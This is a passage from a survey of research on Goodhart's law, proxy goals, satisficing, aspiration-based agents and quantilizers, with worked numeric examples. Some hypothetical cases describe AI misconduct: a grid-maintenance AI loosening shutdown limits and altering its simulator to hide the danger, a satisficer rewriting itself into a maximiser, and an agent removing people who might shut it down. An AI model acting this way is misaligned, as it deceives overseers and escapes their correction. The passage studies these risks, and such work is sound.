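*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024), a paper mainly about KL penalties, proves similar results for an agent that accepts only options scoring above a threshold. These results again assume that the error is independent of V. If the error has a heavy tail and V's is sufficiently lighter, the expected V of accepted options returns to the ordinary average as the threshold rises. If the error's tail shrinks faster than any exponential and V has no upper limit, the expected V grows without limit.

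Heavy-tailed errors may come from ordinary mistakes. El-Mhamdi and Hoang simulated a recommendation algorithm whose users gradually come to want whatever it shows them. The proxy modelled user satisfaction accurately except that it underestimated this addictive effect. Across 100,000 settings of the algorithm, the proxy correlated at 0.8 with true satisfaction. The setting with the highest proxy score, 61,099, had a true score of 986, while the highest true score available was 56,539. El-Mhamdi and Hoang kept the simulation simple on purpose and don't offer it as evidence about real platforms.

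### Wasted selection and active damage

El-Mhamdi and Hoang call Goodhart's law weak when further selection is useless and strong when it is harmful. Further selection is harmful in this sense if it makes V fall from its peak, even if the agent still does better than it would have without selecting at all. As long as the error is independent of V, selection can never make the average outcome worse than picking at random, because an option with a higher V needs less help from the error to reach a given score.

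Selection can push the average V below its starting point only if the error depends on V, with large overestimates more likely for bad options. Suppose half of all options have V = 1 and an error with standard deviation 1, and the other half have V = −1 and an error with standard deviation 3. Both errors are normal, so neither is heavy-tailed. The average V is 0. Among options that score at least 1, the average is 0.33, so mild selection helps. At a threshold of 2, the same share of each group passes and the average is back to 0. At a threshold of 5, more than 99% of the options that pass are bad, and the average is almost −1.

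Gui, Shao and colleagues (2026), in *Whether or Where?*, prove the general version for best-of-n selection when V has upper and lower limits. If the error is normally distributed and its variance is greatest at one particular value of V, then V converges to that value as n grows, however bad that value is. El-Mhamdi and Hoang show that if V has no lower bound, V can fall without limit, even when the error averages zero and has the same variance at every level of V. In their example, worse options have heavier-tailed errors.

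Much therefore depends on whether independent errors are realistic. A commenter on *When is Goodhart catastrophic*, the essay that became the paper by Kwa and colleagues, finds them implausible. Smiles usually indicate happy people, but they would indicate nothing in a world full of artificial smiling faces. An expert's approval of a proposal is normally a good sign, unless the proposal contains superhumanly clever manipulation. Neither error behaves like random noise. The essay's defenders reply that it was meant to show that things can go wrong even with independent errors, and agree that extremal Goodhart is probably more important overall.

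Another commenter objects that a return to the average isn't catastrophic, since the agent started there. The reply is that the average may be terrible. If a machine is powerful enough to reshape the world, a random outcome could leave the world irreversibly in a random state.

When the error isn't independent of V, making a proxy more accurate can make the results of selection worse. In a counterexample from the same discussion, V is standard normal and the error is normal with a standard deviation of 2. If the error applies to every option, selecting harder raises expected V without limit. If the error is removed for every option whose V is above 1 or below −1, only options between those values can still get very high scores by luck. They then dominate the top of the ranking, and expected V can no longer grow beyond about 1.

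This complicates a stronger claim in *If We Succeed* (Russell, 2022), that catastrophe is assured when a machine is highly competent and people can't specify their preferences completely and correctly. If an incomplete objective had independent, light-tailed errors, outcomes would still improve the harder a machine pursued it. Russell's argument is more persuasive when the objective leaves out something the machine can trade away, like the chimney filters, because the machine then scores highest by sacrificing it. Later theorems state precisely when this happens.

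Gui and colleagues examined reward models, AI systems that score a language model's answers, on public collections of answers to maths, science, coding and other tasks. Choosing the highest-scoring answer from a larger pool rarely reduced accuracy, and all the failures in these collections were in code generation. However, each question had only 32 candidate answers, which would seldom include an error that affects only the top-scoring one in 10,000, like the crash in the trading example.

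## How accurate must a goal be before maximising it is safe?

The mathematical results so far are discouraging. Depending on the model, a maximiser can do serious harm if its goal omits something people care about, assigns the wrong value to a single state of the world, or contains less information than a designer could realistically supply. The proofs aren't in dispute, but it's unclear how well their assumptions fit real goals.

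### Goals that leave something out

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, describe the world by a list of attributes, and people want more of each. Limited resources force trade-offs between the attributes, and each attribute has a lowest possible value. The true value V depends on all the attributes, but the proxy U depends on only some. A machine then changes the world step by step until U is as high as possible.

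Their example is a system that recommends content. People care about advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being, and V is the sum of the four. Users have limited attention, so the squares of the four attributes can add up to at most 100. The designers count only revenue and engagement, which are easier to measure. Suppose revenue and engagement start at 1, diversity and well-being start at 7, and none of the four can fall below 0.

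| Stage | Revenue and engagement (each) | Diversity and well-being (each) | Proxy U | True value V |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1 | 7 | 2 | 16 |
| Partway | 5 | 5 | 10 | 20 |
| End | 7.07 | 0 | 14.1 | 14.1 |

The system improves matters at first, then makes them worse than they were at the start. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that if the process converges, every omitted attribute ends at its lowest possible value, for the same reason that the factory in the earlier example spent nothing on chimney filters.

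How much harm this does depends on how low the omitted attributes can go. Neth gives a smaller example with two attributes, happiness x and beauty y, where V = x + y and limited resources require 2^x + 2^y ≤ 20. V is highest, at 6.64, when both are 3.32. Suppose the proxy counts only happiness. If beauty can't fall below 0, the machine ends with x = 4.25 and y = 0, so V is 4.25. If beauty can fall to −10, the machine gives up 10 more units of beauty to raise happiness from 4.25 to 4.32, and V falls to −5.7.

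Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell identify the condition under which every proxy that omits something can lead to an outcome this bad. Roughly, changing the world far enough in any direction must lead to a state that is either impossible or bad. (Formally, for any level of V, the states that satisfy the resource limit and reach that level must form a closed and bounded set.) Maximising the proxy then pushes V below any given level, as long as an omitted attribute can fall far enough. For example, the condition fails if V = x + 2y, where x is happiness and y is beauty, resources require x + y ≤ 5, and the proxy counts only beauty. Each unit of happiness the machine gives up frees resources for a unit of beauty, which adds twice as much to V, so maximising the proxy also maximises V.

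Neth argues that this condition is both too weak and too strong. It is too weak because omitted attributes may not be able to fall far enough to do harm. For example, if beauty can't go below 0, a machine that starts from x = y = 2 raises V from 4 to 4.25. The condition is too strong because it excludes any V that has a worst possible level, even though a bad proxy can still do harm when V has one.

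Neth's alternative, Actual Balance, requires that some omitted attribute starts above its minimum, and that every possible state with that attribute at its minimum is worse than the starting state. If this holds, maximising the proxy eventually leaves people worse off than doing nothing. In the example, Actual Balance holds if the world starts from x = y = 3, where V is 6, because no state with zero beauty is worth more than 4.25. It doesn't hold from x = y = 2. This condition seems more useful because it depends on the actual starting state, not on how far an attribute could hypothetically fall.

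Even when maximising the proxy beats doing nothing, a better goal may be worth finding. Neth weighs the resources needed to find and maximise V against the value lost by maximising the proxy instead, which is 6.64 − 4.25 ≈ 2.4 here.

### Changing the goal along the way

These results apply to a fixed goal. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell note that if the machine could hold every omitted attribute constant, a suitable proxy would rise only when V did. People could also keep revising the proxy. In the recommendation example, revenue and engagement are scarce at the start, so a little attention raises them a lot. Counting only those two is the right choice until all four attributes reach 5, when the operators should stop the system.

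This works only if the machine changes the world slowly enough for people to respond and doesn't waste resources. If it might cut diversity drastically for a tiny gain in revenue, switching it off immediately gives the best available guarantee.

Neth objects that choosing the right proxy at each stage also requires people to measure the attributes they left out, which they may have left out because they couldn't measure them. Stopping when things seem to be getting worse is less demanding, because people only need to know whether V is rising or falling. Even that can be hard to judge if the harm is delayed or has several possible causes.

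### Goals with the wrong weights

Neth also points out that the model doesn't cover proxies that count everything people care about but weigh it wrongly. *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* (Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues, 2026) examines this case using a general definition of an optimiser.

Their optimiser starts with a probability for each state of the world and shifts those probabilities according to its optimising power, k, and a target score, U. When k is 0, the probabilities stay the same. As k rises, the average score never falls, and as k grows without limit, nearly all the probability moves to states that score close to the maximum. One such optimiser multiplies the probability of each state x by e^(k × U(x)), then rescales the results to add up to 1.

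A proxy is catastrophic if every optimiser that pursues it, from every starting distribution, eventually brings the average V to its minimum. It is partly catastrophic if the average instead ends at or below a higher level that people would still consider bad.

If the proxy rises with every attribute that people care about, and the attributes can't grow or shrink without limit, a maximiser will end up at or near a Pareto-optimal state, where nothing can improve without something else getting worse. Cross and colleagues prove that maximising such a proxy can reduce V to a given level if and only if some Pareto-optimal state is that bad. In their example, an agent runs a restaurant and cares about both the number of meals and customer satisfaction. Serving as many meals as possible with no satisfaction at all is Pareto-optimal, because any improvement in the food would mean fewer meals. Maximising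 some proxy that counts both attributes can therefore still eliminate satisfaction completely.

In the happiness example, the weight on beauty has to be about 19 times too small before the result is as bad as omitting beauty altogether. A proxy of x + 0.05y gives beauty some weight but still drives it to 0, because at that point a small gain in beauty requires giving up about 0.053 times as much happiness, which is more than the proxy's weight of 0.05 can justify. With x + 0.5y, which halves the weight on beauty, the machine reaches a V of 6.47, close to the best possible 6.64. Under other constraints, the same error could do more harm, and Cross and colleagues stress that the result depends heavily on which combinations of attributes are possible. A fully catastrophic proxy of this kind requires an arrangement that they consider unnatural.

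### A mistake about a single state

Cross and colleagues also consider a world with a finite number of states, where V and U each give every state a score from 0, the worst imaginable, to 1, the best. Developers accept a proxy if it disagrees with V on no more than a set fraction of the states. If no state scores 1 under V, and the states don't all have the same score, a catastrophic proxy can pass any test that allows even one disagreement.

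The paper's example is a railway junction with two switches. People want both trains to go straight. If one train turns, it loses time, and if both turn, they crash.

| Setting | True value V | Proxy U |
|---|---|---|
| Both trains go straight | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Only train 2 turns | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| Only train 1 turns | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| Both turn and crash | 0.0 | 1.0 |

The proxy is right about three of the four settings, but a maximiser using it still crashes the trains. A network with 20 switches would have about a million settings, and a mistake about one of them could be enough to cause a crash.

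Perfect states make the test easier to pass. If the proxy correctly scores one of them 1, no state can score higher, so an optimiser might choose that perfect state. When people use at least three different ratings, a proxy can therefore be catastrophic only if it wrongly scores every perfect state and at least one other state.

In a world that varies continuously, checking that a proxy U is close to the true goal V on most sampled states cannot rule out catastrophe. Developers might require U to be within 0.01 of V on 99.9% of sampled states. Cross and colleagues prove that a catastrophic proxy can still pass this test, or one with any other tolerance and percentage short of perfection. Their proof starts with a close copy of V and adds a spike at the worst state, where the score rises to 1, making the spike thin enough to pass the chosen test.

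This proof relies on proxies that can be arbitrarily steep. If scores could change only gradually, a spike would need a minimum width, and a strict enough test would rule it out. But limiting steepness might not help much in practice when the world has many variables, because a spike that covers a tenth of the range of each of ten variables occupies only one ten-billionth of the space.

All of these results show that a bad proxy exists, but not that training is likely to produce one. Cross and colleagues acknowledge this, and concede that a copy of V with a spike at the worst state isn't particularly natural. To estimate the likelihood, they would need to know how likely training is to produce each proxy. Machine learning seems to favour simple functions, but how simple a function is depends on the language used to describe it, so this tendency alone isn't enough to determine those probabilities.

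Random mistakes would rarely be catastrophic in that sense, but could still ruin the outcome. Suppose a world has a million states, none with a V above 0.9, and a proxy scores them all correctly except for a random 1%, which get random scores between 0 and 1. About 1,000 of those 10,000 misjudged states will score above 0.9, so a maximiser will choose one of them. It probably won't choose the worst state, but on average it will do no better than picking a state at random.

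### How much information does a safe goal need?

Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, are most interested in worlds where pursuing a random goal competently is much worse than acting at random. They compare two baselines:

- The contemporary value is the best expected V from a policy chosen without any knowledge of the world or of what people want. A robot controlled by an untrained neural network would probably fall over and lie there, which is useless but harmless.
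- The primordial value is the best expected V from an agent that knows the world well but maximises a goal unrelated to what people want. A superintelligent robot with such a goal might rearrange the world into something people wouldn't recognise.

A catastrophe is a result below a safety threshold, t, set somewhere between the two. On this view, the danger comes from competence, because an incompetent agent can't do much damage.

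Their main theorem gives the minimum amount of information about V that a goal must contain for a maximiser to reach the threshold on average:

bits needed ≥ (1/a) × KL(t‖v).

Here v is the primordial value plus half the standard deviation of V under that goal, and KL(t‖v) is the two-option KL divergence in bits. The attainability, a, is the chance that a capable agent could bring about a given outcome if it tried, averaged over the environments it might face. If this chance varies between outcomes, a is the highest such chance.

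Marklund and colleagues explain the theorem with a toy case, to which we can add numbers. Each outcome is either safe, with a value of 1, or unsafe, with a value of 0. Suppose that only 0.1% of outcomes are safe, but that a random policy leads to a safe one 90% of the time. The threshold is 0.5. The argument then runs as follows:

1. Only 1% of outcomes are attainable, and the designer doesn't know which. We can picture this by giving each outcome a random label from 1 to 100. After the designer has fixed the goal, someone draws a label, and only outcomes with that label are attainable.
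2. The agent learns which label it is and chooses the outcome with that label that scores highest. The designer therefore has to make safe outcomes come first under many different labels.
3. Under any one label, a goal with no information about V would put a safe outcome first 0.1% of the time. Raising this to 50% takes at least 0.5 × log₂(0.5/0.001) + 0.5 × log₂(0.5/0.999) ≈ 4 bits.
4. Whether one outcome is safe reveals nothing about any other, so information about one label is no help with the rest. Over 100 labels, the goal needs about 400 bits.

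This is a tiny amount of information, but the amount needed grows as outcomes become harder to attain. If only one outcome in a billion were attainable, the goal would need about 4 billion bits, or half a gigabyte.

Marklund and colleagues argue that realistic goals would need far more information. They imagine an AI system that maintains the software for an energy grid. If its goal is to reduce outages and pass simulation tests, it might loosen the safety limits that trigger shutdowns and then alter the simulator to hide the danger. Designers could forbid this trick, but not every similar one. An outcome here is a complete record of future requests, data and logs, so describing one might take terabytes, and a safe goal might have to cover millions or billions of outcomes.

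The terabyte figure seems too high as an estimate of what the theorem requires. It is the amount of information needed to describe one outcome in full, but the theorem depends on how much is needed to pick out a safe one. If one outcome in a thousand is safe, that takes only about 10 bits. It would take terabytes only if safe outcomes were astronomically rare.

The theorem is still stronger in one respect than those of Cross and colleagues. Its result is averaged over all the values that people might have, so it applies to every goal with too little information, not just to a few contrived ones.

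### What if goals generalise from examples?

Much of the pessimism comes from treating the values of different outcomes as independent. Under this assumption, someone who learned that a blackout on Monday is bad would learn nothing about a blackout on Tuesday. People generalise better than that, and AI systems that learn goals from examples do too, at least to some extent.

Marklund and colleagues partly relax the independence assumption in a second theorem. They sort outcomes into groups known to the agent. Outcomes in the same group have the same value, but the values of different groups are still independent. The formula stays the same, except that a is now the chance that at least one outcome in a group is attainable. They doubt that this helps much, because similar outcomes are usually attainable under similar conditions. If the outcomes in a group are always either all attainable or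 all unattainable, the group is no easier to attain than a single outcome.

But this is an extreme case. Suppose a group contains a million outcomes, each with a one-in-a-million chance of being attainable. If they are all attainable together or not at all, the group's chance is also one in a million, and with the earlier threshold and share of safe outcomes, a goal needs about 4 million bits. If their chances are independent, at least one is attainable about 63% of the time, and a goal needs only about 6 bits. Reality is presumably in between. An energy company can probably bring about some future in which the lights stay on, even if it can't bring about any particular set of log files.

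The second theorem also does not allow an agent to learn about one group from another, and Marklund and colleagues leave richer kinds of generalisation to future work. If V were a weighted sum of 100 known attributes, a designer could specify each weight with 10 bits and the whole goal with 1,000 bits, however many outcomes there were. The goal's safety would then depend on how accurate the weights were, and fairly rough weights were good enough in the happiness example.

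A rule learned from examples would also have to hold in the unusual states that a maximiser seeks out, where examples are scarce and extremal Goodhart is most likely. Better generalisation could therefore greatly reduce the information needed to specify a goal without making that goal safe to maximise. Letting the agent keep learning might help more. The theorems assume that the designer fixes the goal in advance, but an agent that asked questions and accepted corrections as it went wouldn't need all the information at the start.

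### When limited optimisation helps

Marklund and colleagues also prove a more hopeful result, which they call Goldilocks' law, for an agent that weighs its proxy score against a KL penalty for departing from the best uninformed policies. However little information about V the designer can supply, some proxy containing no more than that amount lets the agent beat the contemporary value at some level of optimisation pressure. When the numbers of policies and outcomes are finite, the only condition is that the uninformed policies sometimes differ in how well they turn out. Otherwise the agent would gain nothing by choosing between them.

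The proof uses a proxy that is mostly random noise plus a small fraction of V. The noise affects the scores of good and bad policies equally, so slightly favouring high scores selects slightly better policies on average. Expected V therefore rises at first as the pressure increases from zero.

This is another existence result. It shows that a good proxy exists, but a particular proxy may do harm at any pressure. The penalised agent shifts probabilities in the same way as the optimiser that multiplies them by e^(k × U), so we can see both possibilities in the railway example. The table gives the average V as the optimising power rises.

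| Optimising power k | V if all four settings start equally likely | V if the crash starts at 1% and the others at 33% |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.66 |
| 1 | 0.49 | 0.70 |
| 10 | 0.26 | 0.81 |
| 20 | 0.11 | 0.73 |
| 50 | 0.01 | 0.16 |

If all four settings start equally likely, optimisation does harm straight away, because the proxy's one mistake outweighs what it gets right. If the crash starts rare, optimisation raises V until k reaches about 9, then lowers it. The average proxy score keeps rising in both cases, so an operator who watched only that score couldn't tell when to stop.

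## Does aiming for "good enough" remove the danger?

A threshold allows an agent to stop short of the top of the proxy ranking, but doesn't force it to.

### Stopping because thinking is costly

*A Behavioral Model of Rational Choice* (Simon, 1955) starts from the limits on what people know and can compute. In the middle of a chess game, there are about 10^24 ways to play the next sixteen moves. Simon experimented with two such positions, looking only for a line of play that led to a clearly won position and checking the replies that might spoil it. He had to examine fewer than 100 lines in each. A player who searches this way only has to recognise a good move, and can stop after finding one.

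Simon's other main example is a house seller who regards any price above $15,000 as satisfactory. This looks irrational if the seller has offers of both $16,000 and $25,000, but offers often come one at a time. Simon showed that a seller who knew the probabilities of future offers could calculate the best threshold for each day, which is the average price the seller can expect after refusing that day's offer.

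Suppose a seller gets one offer a day of $12,000, $16,000 or $20,000, with equal probability, and must accept whatever comes on the last day. The best threshold for accepting an offer on the day before that is $16,000, the average offer. One day earlier it is (16,000 + 16,000 + 20,000) / 3 ≈ $17,333, and a day before that it is about $18,222. The threshold gets closer to $20,000 the more days remain. This seller is a maximiser who uses a threshold to get the highest average price.

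In *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents*, Russell and Subramanian (1995) wanted a more general theory than Simon's. They call an agent bounded-optimal if, of all the programs its machine can run, it runs the one with the highest expected utility in the environments it may face. One of their examples is a mail sorter that has to choose a bin for each letter before the next one arrives. Suppose it has three procedures, which take 2, 5 and 7 seconds and have expected utilities of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.7. Russell and Subramanian prove that when the deadline is known, the best program is the highest-quality procedure that finishes in time. If letters arrive every 6 seconds, that is the 5-second procedure. On a machine twice as fast, the slowest procedure takes 3.5 seconds and becomes the best choice.

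The sorter settles for 0.5 only because its machine is slow. A bounded-optimal trading agent that pursued U might likewise trade aggressively because it couldn't work out how to manipulate the market in time, and a faster computer would remove that protection.

In *How to think about satisficing*, Tucker (2016) distinguishes two kinds of agent that knowingly choose less than the best. The first wants as much as possible but accepts less because of a competing consideration, such as somebody's rights. The second wants only a certain amount, for its own sake, and stops when it has that. Tucker reserves the word "satisficing" for the second kind, and finds that most published defences of satisficing support only the first. An agent that stops because more thinking would take too much effort is closer to the first kind. Designers need something like the second kind to restrain a machine that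 can easily find the best option.

### What a threshold leaves open

Suppose a satisficer chooses among the four trading plans with a threshold of U = 5. Trading aggressively (U = 6) and manipulating the market (U = 100) both pass, so the outcome depends on how the agent picks between them.

| How the agent picks | Chance of a crash | Average true value V |
|---|---|---|
| Considers the highest-scoring plan first | 100% | −900 |
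| Chooses evenly between the two plans that pass | 50% | −447.5 |
| Samples the trader's ordinary plans until one passes | 0.1% | 4.1 |

In the last row, the trader produces an aggressive plan 999 times for every crash, so V is 0.999 × 5 + 0.001 × (−900) ≈ 4.1. This is better than the trader's own average of 2.11, but the safety comes from the trader's habit of rarely producing crashes. The agent in that row is in effect a quantilizer with q = 0.1.

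Simon recognised this gap. He noted that we can't predict which good move a chess player will make without a theory of the order in which the player considers moves.

The height of the threshold matters too. If it rises from 5 to 7, the crash is the only plan that passes, and every satisficer that keeps looking eventually chooses it. A person would need to sample about 10,000 ordinary plans to find one that passed, and would presumably lower the threshold first. Simon suggested that aspirations fall when satisfactory options are hard to find and rise when they are easy to find. This rule is sensible for people but would be bad for a powerful machine. A machine that easily found plans scoring above 5 would raise its threshold, and might soon have no acceptable plan except the crash.

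A threshold that is out of reach causes a different problem. Shinriki, Kono and Takahashi (2026), in *Satisficing as competitive Bayesian weighting*, study a learner that repeatedly chooses between options with unknown rewards. It values each option by

(share of past trials) × (average reward so far − target).

Suppose option A has had 90% of the trials and averages 0.6, while option B has had 10% and averages 0.3. With a target of 0.5, A scores 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09 and B scores 0.1 × (−0.2) = −0.02, so the learner stays with A. With a target of 0.9, A scores −0.27 and B scores −0.06, so the learner switches to B, the option it knows less about. When the target is unattainable, the learner keeps switching between options, which is harmless in a simple test but less so if some untried options are dangerous.

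### Can a satisficer turn into a maximiser?

Armstrong (2011), in *Satisficers want to become maximisers*, argues that a satisficer able to modify itself can very easily reach its threshold by becoming a maximiser. A maximiser achieves at least as much expected utility as an otherwise identical satisficer, unless others penalise it for being a maximiser. If the satisficer's original plan was complicated and rewriting its own code is simple, rewriting is the easier way to succeed.

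A commenter on the post gives a case where rewriting is the only way. Sally, a satisficer with a threshold of 9 paperclips, is about to enter a game show that starts with a coin toss. If she loses the toss, she gets 8 paperclips. If she wins, the host offers her 9, and if she turns those down, she gets 10. Sally knows she would accept the 9, because they meet her threshold.

- As a satisficer, she expects 0.5 × 8 + 0.5 × 9 = 8.5, which is too low.
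- As a maximiser, she would hold out for the 10, and expects 0.5 × 8 + 0.5 × 10 = 9.

She therefore rewrites herself before the toss. She wouldn't need to if she could commit to a whole strategy in advance, but then she would commit to the maximiser's strategy anyway.

The satisficer could also build a separate maximiser to do the work, even if it were forbidden to modify its own code. That maximiser might keep optimising long after the satisficer's target had been met.

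Armstrong concludes that unless designers include exceptionally good rules against such moves, we should assume satisficers are as likely to be dangerous as maximisers. This seems too strong. The argument shows that if any plan meets the threshold, becoming a maximiser probably does too, but not that the satisficer prefers this to other plans that pass. Armstrong agrees in the comments that the agent is indifferent between them. The danger therefore depends, again, on how the agent chooses. An agent that takes the easiest plan may well build a maximiser, whereas one that samples a human trader's plans, as a quantilizer does, would rarely draw a plan to build one.

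One possible repair is to require that the agent's expected utility stay above the threshold in future. But according to the discussion of Armstrong's post, an agent already above the threshold could comply by blinding itself or switching itself off, because its expected utility can't fall if it never learns anything new.

### Capping the utility function

Another approach is to keep the maximiser but cap its utility, so that 10 paperclips are worth no more than 9. This removes one problem. An agent that only requires an expected 9 paperclips could accept a gamble with a 10^−100 chance of producing 10^101, because the gamble yields 10 on average. An agent with capped utility values that gamble at 9 × 10^−100 and would much rather make 9 paperclips.

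The capped agent still maximises, though. In the simplest version, its utility is 1 if it makes at least 9 paperclips and 0 otherwise. Its expected utility is then the probability of making at least 9:

1 × Pr(at least 9) + 0 × Pr(fewer than 9) = Pr(at least 9).

Like the earlier system that had to make exactly 15 widgets, the agent always has a reason to seek more certainty, for example by recounting its paperclips endlessly. Going from 99% to 99.9% certainty is an improvement, and so is going from there to 99.99%. The gains get smaller, but nothing in its utility function offsets them.

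Capping can therefore fail in the trading case even though aggressive trading is good enough on average. Suppose aggressive trading has a 95% chance of reaching a proxy score of 5, and market manipulation has a 99.9% chance. An agent that maximises its chance of reaching 5 will choose manipulation and crash the market, because doing so raises that chance by 4.9 percentage points.

Designers could let the agent stop once the probability reaches 95%, but this turns it back into a satisficer, and both plans meet that threshold. They could instead penalise it for the resources it uses and the disruption it causes, which would help as long as the penalty covered whatever people cared about. The penalty would be part of the proxy, so designers would face the same difficulties in specifying it.

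### Aiming for a target

Since 2023, the SatisfIA research project has tried to design agents that don't maximise any measure of the world. In *Formal framework, basic algorithm*, Heitzig, Dima and Fischer (2024) give the agent an aspiration, which is a target for the expected total of some measure. The agent must hit this target exactly on average, whereas a satisficer told to get at least that much could still maximise the measure.

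Their example is a household robot that shops for apples. At the market it can buy 3 apples or 6. It can walk there, which always gets it there before closing time, or take public transport, which does so with probability 2/3. It can also stay at home. Suppose its target is 2.5 apples.

| First action | Possible average number of apples | Target adjusted to fit |
|---|---|---|
| Walk | 3 to 6 | 3 |
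| Take public transport | 2 to 4 | 2.5 |
| Stay at home | 0 | 0 |

The robot picks two candidate actions, one with an adjusted target of at least 2.5 and one with an adjusted target of at most 2.5, and chooses between them with probabilities that average out to 2.5. If it picks walking and staying at home, it walks with probability 5/6, buying 3 apples if it does, for an average of 5/6 × 3 = 2.5.

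If the robot picks public transport instead, it can do so with certainty, because its target of 2.5 apples is already within that option's range of 2 to 4. It must then adjust the target after seeing whether it arrived in time. The target was a quarter of the way up the range, so if the robot is in time, the new target is a quarter of the way up the market's range of 3 to 6, which is 3.75. If it is too late, the new target is 0. The robot arrives in time with probability 2/3, so the average is still 2/3 × 3.75 = 2.5. To average 3.75 apples at the market, it buys 6 a quarter of the time and 3 otherwise.

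Heitzig, Dima and Fischer prove that this procedure hits the target exactly, on average, if the target is achievable and the agent correctly predicts the effects of its actions. They work backwards from the end of the task to show that neither the mixing nor the rescaling changes the expected total.

*Non-maximizing policies that fulfill multi-criterion aspirations in expectation* (Dima, Fischer and colleagues, 2024) extends the method to target ranges and to several measures at once. For example, an agent could aim to buy ten pieces of fruit, in any mixture of apples and oranges, for at most €1 each. At each step, the agent shifts the target range to fit what is still possible and shrinks it where necessary. Even an agent that starts with a target of "at least this much" may later aim for a range that excludes the maximum, so it avoids maximising in more situations than a satisficer would.

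The robot is not always moderate. If its target is outside an action's range, the agent moves the target to the nearest end of that range, and after taking the action it behaves exactly like a maximiser or a minimiser. For example, if the robot walks to the market, it has to buy as few apples as it can with a target of 3, and as many as it can with a target of 6. The designers suggest calculating the ranges from more moderate policies, which would keep the targets away from the extremes.

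### Choosing among the ways to hit the target

Hitting a target on average is a weak requirement. Heitzig and colleagues warn that an agent told to restore the Earth's average temperature to its pre-industrial level could meet that target on average by randomising between an ice age and a runaway greenhouse effect. The trading plans allow something similar if the target is an expected U of exactly 5.

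| Mixture | Expected U | Variance of U | Expected V |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trade carefully 1/3 of the time, aggressively 2/3 | 5 | 2 | 4.3 |
| Hold the index fund 96% of the time, cause a crash 4% | 5 | 380 | −35 |

Because many plans hit the target, the agent needs some further basis for choosing among them, and it can use explicit safety criteria without giving up its guarantee. Dima and colleagues propose several, including low variance, similarity to a default policy (such as one learned from people), and low "disordering potential", a measure of how unpredictable the agent could make the world from its new position, whether by malfunction or on purpose.

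The agent's choice depends on how it compares the mixtures. Low variance clearly favours the first. But if the agent compared whole mixtures by their KL divergence from the trader, it would choose the second, whose divergence is 0.87 nats, compared with 1.20 for the first. The second mixture mostly holds the index fund, as the trader often does, and its small chance of a crash adds little to the divergence. Dima and colleagues' version scores each action before its final probability is known, using a provisional probability that would be 1/3 here. Market manipulation then scores ln((1/3) / 0.0001) ≈ 8.1 and aggressive trading about 1.2, so the agent would avoid the crash.

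Dima and colleagues also advise against optimising the safety criteria too hard, since each is only a rough measure of safety. They suggest that the agent choose actions at random, favouring those that score well on a combination of the criteria.

### Moderate goals, extreme means

Critics of the project doubt that maximisation is the main problem. A moderate target does not limit what an agent will do to reach it. An agent that wants only a few trillion paperclips may still come into conflict with people, who would shut it down if they knew about its goal. The surest way to get its paperclips might be to remove anyone who could interfere.

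The designers largely agree, replying that aspirations may be necessary for a safe design but were never meant to be sufficient. They would also have the system reject tasks that conflict with other people's foreseeable goals, perhaps by submitting its plans to a human jury. Its safety criteria would include measures of how much power it holds at each step, so that it avoids plans that depend on taking control. They don't want to rely on random choice among acceptable plans, because dangerous plans may not be rare enough.

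This reply is reasonable, but it makes safety depend mostly on the safety criteria and the jury rather than on the target. It also doesn't fully answer Armstrong's argument. An agent aiming for a U of 5 has no reason to build a machine that pushes U to 100, but it might build one that maximises the probability of success. The project's *Informal introduction* (Jacobs, Heitzig and colleagues, 2024) concedes that the agent might cause others to maximise, but treats the problem as out of scope.

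The idea is also difficult to apply to current AI systems. The introduction requires a decision procedure that programmers write by hand, which rules out systems that consist of a single large neural network. *Aspiration-based Q-Learning* (Dumas and Heitzig, 2023), an earlier attempt to train agents to aim for a target, showed promise when the agent only had to choose repeatedly among a few options, but fell short in more complex settings. Dima and colleagues later reported encouraging preliminary results from learning with a single measure, though their guarantee still depends on the agent correctly predicting the effects of its actions.

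## How does a quantilizer work, and what does it guarantee?

A quantilizer chooses among the actions that pass a threshold in proportion to their probability under its base distribution, whereas a threshold alone doesn't specify how to choose. Taylor proved that choosing this way limits the expected harm from errors in the proxy, even if nobody knows where the errors are.

### The algorithm

A quantilizer needs a base distribution P, a proxy U and a fraction q, which is greater than 0 and at most 1. It then works as follows:

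1. Calculate the expected utility of every action under U, and rank the actions from highest to lowest.
2. Go down the ranking, adding up the base probabilities, until the total reaches q. If the last action would take the total past q, count only the part of its probability that fits.
3. Discard everything else.
4. Divide the remaining probabilities by q, so that they add up to 1, and draw an action at random.

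If q is 0.25 for the trader in the earlier example, the quantilizer keeps the two highest-scoring plans, market manipulation and aggressive trading, which have a combined base probability of 0.1. The remaining 0.15 comes from careful trading, which has a base probability of 0.4. Dividing the probabilities it keeps by 0.25 gives a 0.04% chance of manipulation, a 39.96% chance of aggressive trading and a 60% chance of careful trading.

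The fraction q is a share of base probability, not of the number of plans or the range of scores. A rule that kept the top quarter of the four plans by number would keep only the crash, and so would a rule that kept every plan scoring within 10% of the maximum. Either rule would choose the crash every time.

When several actions tie at the cut-off, *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (2022) divides the remaining probability in proportion to P among them. *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?* (Carey, 2019) instead puts them in an arbitrary order. Both methods give the same average U and the same guarantees.

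An agent can quantilize by sampling actions instead of listing every possible one. With q = 0.1, it could draw 10,000 plans from a model of the trader, score them all and pick one at random from the best 1,000. A tiny q requires much more computation. If q were one in a billion, the agent would have to draw well over a billion plans. Carey describes a version that learns from human demonstrations, ranking them by proxy score and imitating only the top fraction. Such an agent has only a sample from P and imitates imperfectly, so the theorems apply to it only approximately.

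LessWrong's *Quantilization*, an index of forum posts on the subject, describes the quantilizer as more a theoretical tool than a practical design. That seems fair for powerful systems, though Carey built quantilizers for a few simple games and simulations.

### From imitation to maximising

The next table shows what happens to the four trading plans as q gets smaller. The "cost limit" is 1/q times the trader's own average hidden cost of 0.20.

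| q | What the quantilizer does | Average U | Average hidden cost c | Cost limit | Average V |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Imitates the trader | 2.31 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 2.11 |
| 0.5 | Trades carefully 80% of the time, aggressively 19.98%, crash 0.02% | 3.62 | 0.40 | 0.40 | 3.22 |
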